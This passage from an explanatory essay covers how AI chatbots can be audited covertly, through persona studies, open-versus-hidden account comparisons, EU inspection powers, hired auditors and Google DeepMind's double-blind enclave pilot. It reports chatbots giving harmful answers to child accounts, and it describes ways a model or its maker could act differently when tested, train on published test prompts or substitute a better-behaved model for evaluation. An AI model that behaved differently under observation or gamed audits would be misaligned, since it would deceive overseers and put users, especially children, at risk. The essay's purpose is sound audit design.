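But even 600 prompts would have given a failure rate only for prompts the researchers chose because they looked dangerous. To get a failure rate for ordinary use, a tester also has to weight the results by how often people send such prompts, as a laboratory can with its blind fingerprint cases.

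If one in 10,000 messages from teenagers resembles these prompts and ChatGPT never fails on the others, the overall rate is about 5 harmful answers per 100,000 messages. If one in 500 does, the rate is about 106 per 100,000. The study cannot distinguish between these cases, because only OpenAI has the records that would show the real share. Even a low rate would not settle whether the product is safe for children. At 10 million messages a day, 5 per 100,000 would be 500 harmful answers a day, many of them to children already in trouble.

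The prompts also vary widely in how dangerous they are. One asks for the best foods for overcoming stress and another asks whether steroids make people taller, yet each counts as much as a question about overdoses. Graders also have to judge whether a response is harmful, whereas the contents of a test urine sample are known in advance. When asked how people hide being drunk at school, ChatGPT listed mints and eye drops, then suggested encouraging a friend who does this to be honest. The researchers counted this as harmful, but other graders might not, since the information is common knowledge. A campaign group has an interest in alarming results, so independent graders would have made the figure more convincing.

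The report also compares its 66% for eating disorders with 41% in the group's 2023 study, and concludes that ChatGPT had not improved. This comparison can reveal degradation only if both studies used the same prompts and the same standard for harm.

Even so, a single suicide note written for a 13-year-old's account shows that OpenAI's safeguards can fail, since under the company's published rules its models should not encourage or enable self-harm. A failure rate is needed to compare products or notice a change, but not to show that a safeguard can fail. The report lists a similar finding about Google's Gemini, which exchanged sexual messages with an account for a 13-year-old.

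The accounts also tested whether OpenAI would notice them. OpenAI forbids using ChatGPT to promote self-harm and threatens action against accounts that break its rules, but it took none against these three. Three accounts are too few to show much. If OpenAI normally caught 60% of such accounts, it would still miss all three 6% of the time.

### Asking the same questions openly and covertly

A direct test for context-dependent misbehaviour would send the same questions from an ordinary account and from one openly identified as a test account. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's study comes close, because it used the same 60 prompts in the app and through the API. ChatGPT gave a harmful answer to 45 of the prompts in the app, but it gave at least one harmful answer to only 36 through the API, even though the study sent each prompt 20 times there.

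The researchers did not announce themselves in either the app or the API, so the gap between the two does not show how ChatGPT treats declared tests. They suggest that hidden instructions in the app may make the model more compliant. The gap could also come from differences in the conversations. In the app, each prompt followed earlier messages on the same subject, and the researchers pressed on after a refusal, whereas the API received only the prompts.

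Chance is another possibility. With the same questions in both settings, only those with different results are informative. If b questions get a harmful answer only in the first setting and c only in the second, the standard test is

(b − c)² / (b + c)

A value above 3.84 would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. Here the totals of 45 and 36 make b − c equal to 9, but they don't determine b and c individually. If nine prompts failed only in the app and none only through the API, the value is 9 and the gap is probably real. If 20 failed only in the app and 11 only through the API, the value is 2.6 and the gap could easily be luck.

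A proper experiment would give half of the accounts ordinary names, label the others as belonging to a safety institute, and send the same questions from both. If 18 of 200 questions got a harmful answer only from the ordinary accounts and six only from the labelled ones, McNemar's test would give (18 − 6)² / (18 + 6) = 6, which is good evidence that the label matters. The result would not show whether the label itself changed the model's answers or the company treated the accounts differently. In either case, a regulator could not assume that official test results apply to the public.

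The same design can test other parts of a persona. An account registered to a 40-year-old could send Bridget's questions word for word. If the answers were the same, ChatGPT was not using the registered age.

### When the company can recognise the tester

A company may be able to recognize a persona study from the account's payment method, location and questions. The API part of the 2025 study would have been easy to notice, because few customers send the same question about self-harm 20 times. A company that wanted a good result could have given that account safer answers.

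The three app accounts would have been harder to treat specially. A filter that looked for a 13-year-old asking a series of questions about suicide would have caught Bridget, but it would also have caught real children asking the same questions. If the company can't tell the two apart, it can pass the test only by protecting both. This makes a test with a realistic persona hard to cheat on, even when the company knows that testers use that persona. Volkswagen could cheat because its software could recognize the official speed pattern, which no customer drove.

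The report prints all 60 prompts in an appendix, which lets other researchers repeat the study but also lets any company train its model on them. The researchers had switched off the setting that allows OpenAI to train on their conversations, so publishing the prompts undid part of that protection. A tester could instead write 120 prompts, divide them at random, publish half and keep the rest secret. If a later model gives harmful answers to 10% of the published half and 40% of the secret half, its makers have improved its answers to the published prompts without fixing the underlying problem.

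Under the strictest definition, an audit resists manipulation if any model that gave the recorded answers would have to behave about as well on questions the tester never asked. No fixed list of prompts can guarantee this for a chatbot, because a model could answer those prompts safely and everything else harmfully. Drawing questions at random from a large pool gives a weaker guarantee, provided the company cannot tell which questions are tests. The company then has to decide how its model behaves before knowing what the tester will ask, so the 3/n rule applies to the whole pool. If 300 questions produce no harmful answers, the failure rate across the pool is below about 1%.

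Covert testers usually have to break the company's rules by giving false names and ages and sending requests that the usage policies forbid. Losing an account matters little to a campaign group that can open another, but more to academics who need the service for other work. A company could promise not to punish testers as long as they act in good faith, keep the answers private until it has had time to respond, and identify their accounts afterwards. It would not need to know in advance who they were. Testers could deposit their list of accounts and prompts with a third party before they start, as a safeguard against publishing only the worst results.

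The Center for Countering Digital Hate asks more broadly for laws that require companies to publish risk assessments, which independent experts could audit, and to give researchers access to model outputs, safety test data and records of attempts to provoke bad answers. Records of real use would particularly help persona studies, because researchers could estimate how often chatbots fail in ordinary use.

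### European inspectors may use a false name

Article 14 of the EU's market surveillance regulation (2019/1020) explicitly lets public authorities acquire product samples under a cover identity and inspect them. A summary on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, also lists unannounced inspections of a company's premises and investigations started on an authority's own initiative among the authorities' powers. An inspector who buys a toy as an ordinary customer gets the same toy that other customers get, much as the West Virginia researchers did with cars when they rented them instead of asking Volkswagen for some.

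The EU's AI Act extends these powers to AI. *Article 74*, as published by the European Commission, expands the word "product" in the 2019 regulation to include every AI system that the Act covers. Authorities may also carry out unannounced inspections and acquire samples remotely. *Recital 156*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, says that the existing surveillance system should apply "in its entirety".

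An official could therefore presumably open a chatbot account under an invented name and keep the answers as evidence. Neither law defines a sample of an online service. It might be one conversation or thousands, and a company could dispute this in court. When a chatbot's maker also built the underlying model, as with ChatGPT, the Act as passed in 2024 gave the authorities' powers to the European Commission's AI Office.

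Article 74 has no start date of its own, so it applies from the Act's general date of 2 August 2026 (Zenner, 2024). But an amendment in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028. Until then, officials who pose as customers can mainly check the Act's bans on certain practices and its rule that chatbots must make clear that they are machines.

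Once the high-risk duties apply, an authority will be able to compare how a high-risk system performs in open and covert tests. Article 74 entitles the authority to full access to the system's documentation and its training and testing data, where necessary for the authority's work. The authority can see the source code only if that is necessary and other forms of testing have failed or proved insufficient. It could repeat the company's own tests from a false account and check whether the results match the documents.

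### Auditors that the company hires

American companies face no such inspections under the White House accord of September 2026, which is voluntary. Under the accord, companies that develop the most advanced models should have internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that oversees the other three (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The six signatories have agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026, but *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

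Mascellino's account covers what the auditors should assess, but not whether they may test without notice. A company that knows which auditor it has hired could still agree to let the auditor open accounts whenever it chooses, under names the company never learns. Analysts at the Houston laboratory similarly knew about the blind programme but not which cases belonged to it.

Hidden accounts would suit the accord, whose auditors are supposed to find out whether controls work. An auditor could open 100 accounts, break the same rule on each, and count how many the company acts on. If it acted on 60, the true rate would be between about 50% and 70%, a much more precise estimate than three accounts could give.

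Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord also does not specify more basic things: who is qualified to audit, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with very different audits. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter standards, but she is right about the gap. She welcomes a new scheme that retests AI agents every quarter, but a quarterly test on a known date could easily miss a temporary fault. Tests at the start of July and October 2025 would both have missed Anthropic's routing error, which began and ended between those dates.

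Some companies have instead brought evaluators inside. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announces that a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, has begun to receive access similar to an employee's. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. METR's staff can see information that no outsider could get by posing as a user, but Anthropic knows who they are.

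Even so, embedded evaluators could make covert tests much better. If Anthropic gave them server records, they could check whether the hidden accounts received the same model and instructions as everyone else, which an outsider can only infer from the answers. They could also measure how common each kind of request is.

Inside access is useful only if evaluators are free to report bad news. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter signed by more than 100 people, sets out what this requires. According to the letter, AI companies should not own or govern the evaluators' organisations or have other significant business with them, and payment must not depend on the findings. Evaluators should also keep full editorial control and be open about their methods and access. Those running hidden tests would have to wait until the tests were over to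 disclose these details.

### Google DeepMind's double-blind pilot

In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced what it called the first double-blind evaluation of a leading company's private model. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) uses "double-blind" to mean that Google could not see the evaluators' questions and the evaluators could not see the model's weights. In a medical trial, the term means that neither the patients nor the doctors know who is getting the real drug.

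The pilot was meant to prevent benchmark contamination, in which a model has been trained on the test questions. Evaluators normally send their questions to the company's servers and have to trust the company not to keep them. The alternative is for the company to hand over its model's weights, which are a valuable secret. In the pilot, both sides put their material into an enclave, a sealed part of a computer designed to stop even its operator from reading the contents.

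OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes the software that coordinated the process. The auditing institute AVERI tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unreleased prompts from MLCommons, a consortium that makes AI benchmarks. Singapore's AI safety institute then tested it with its own prompts. Google could not see the prompts or the answers. Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute had tried the method in 2024, but with an old public model and public data, so neither side had confidential material to protect.

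This was still an open test, because Google had agreed to it and the evaluators knew which model they were testing. The model had to read the questions, so it could recognise them as a test as easily as any other test questions. A persona study has the opposite strengths, because the company does not know about the test but could read every question in its records.

Testing a model in the enclave also doesn't establish that customers get the same model. A company could put a carefully behaved version inside and sell another. The evaluators could check by sending harmless prompts to both and using the tests for model substitution to compare the answers. They would also have to rely on the protections of the enclave, which in the pilot ran on Google's own cloud.

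Secrecy lets a tester reuse questions, which helps detect degradation. Suppose a model's accuracy falls from 95% to 90%, with 7% of its answers changing from right to wrong and 2% from wrong to right. With new questions each time, a tester needs about 340 before the change and 340 after it. Asking the same questions both times reduces this to about 220, because only the changed answers affect the comparison. On an ordinary server, the company might have trained on the questions between the two tests.

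Evaluators could also combine the enclave with hidden accounts. They would randomly split a set of secret questions, put half into the enclave and send the other half to the public chatbot from ordinary-looking accounts. If the model gave harmful answers to 5% of questions in the enclave and 15% in public, about 110 questions in each half would usually be enough to detect the difference. The public chatbot normally has extra filters that should make it safer, so the company would need to explain a worse result there. The evaluators would have to write new questions before the next round, because those sent to the public chatbot would no longer be secret.
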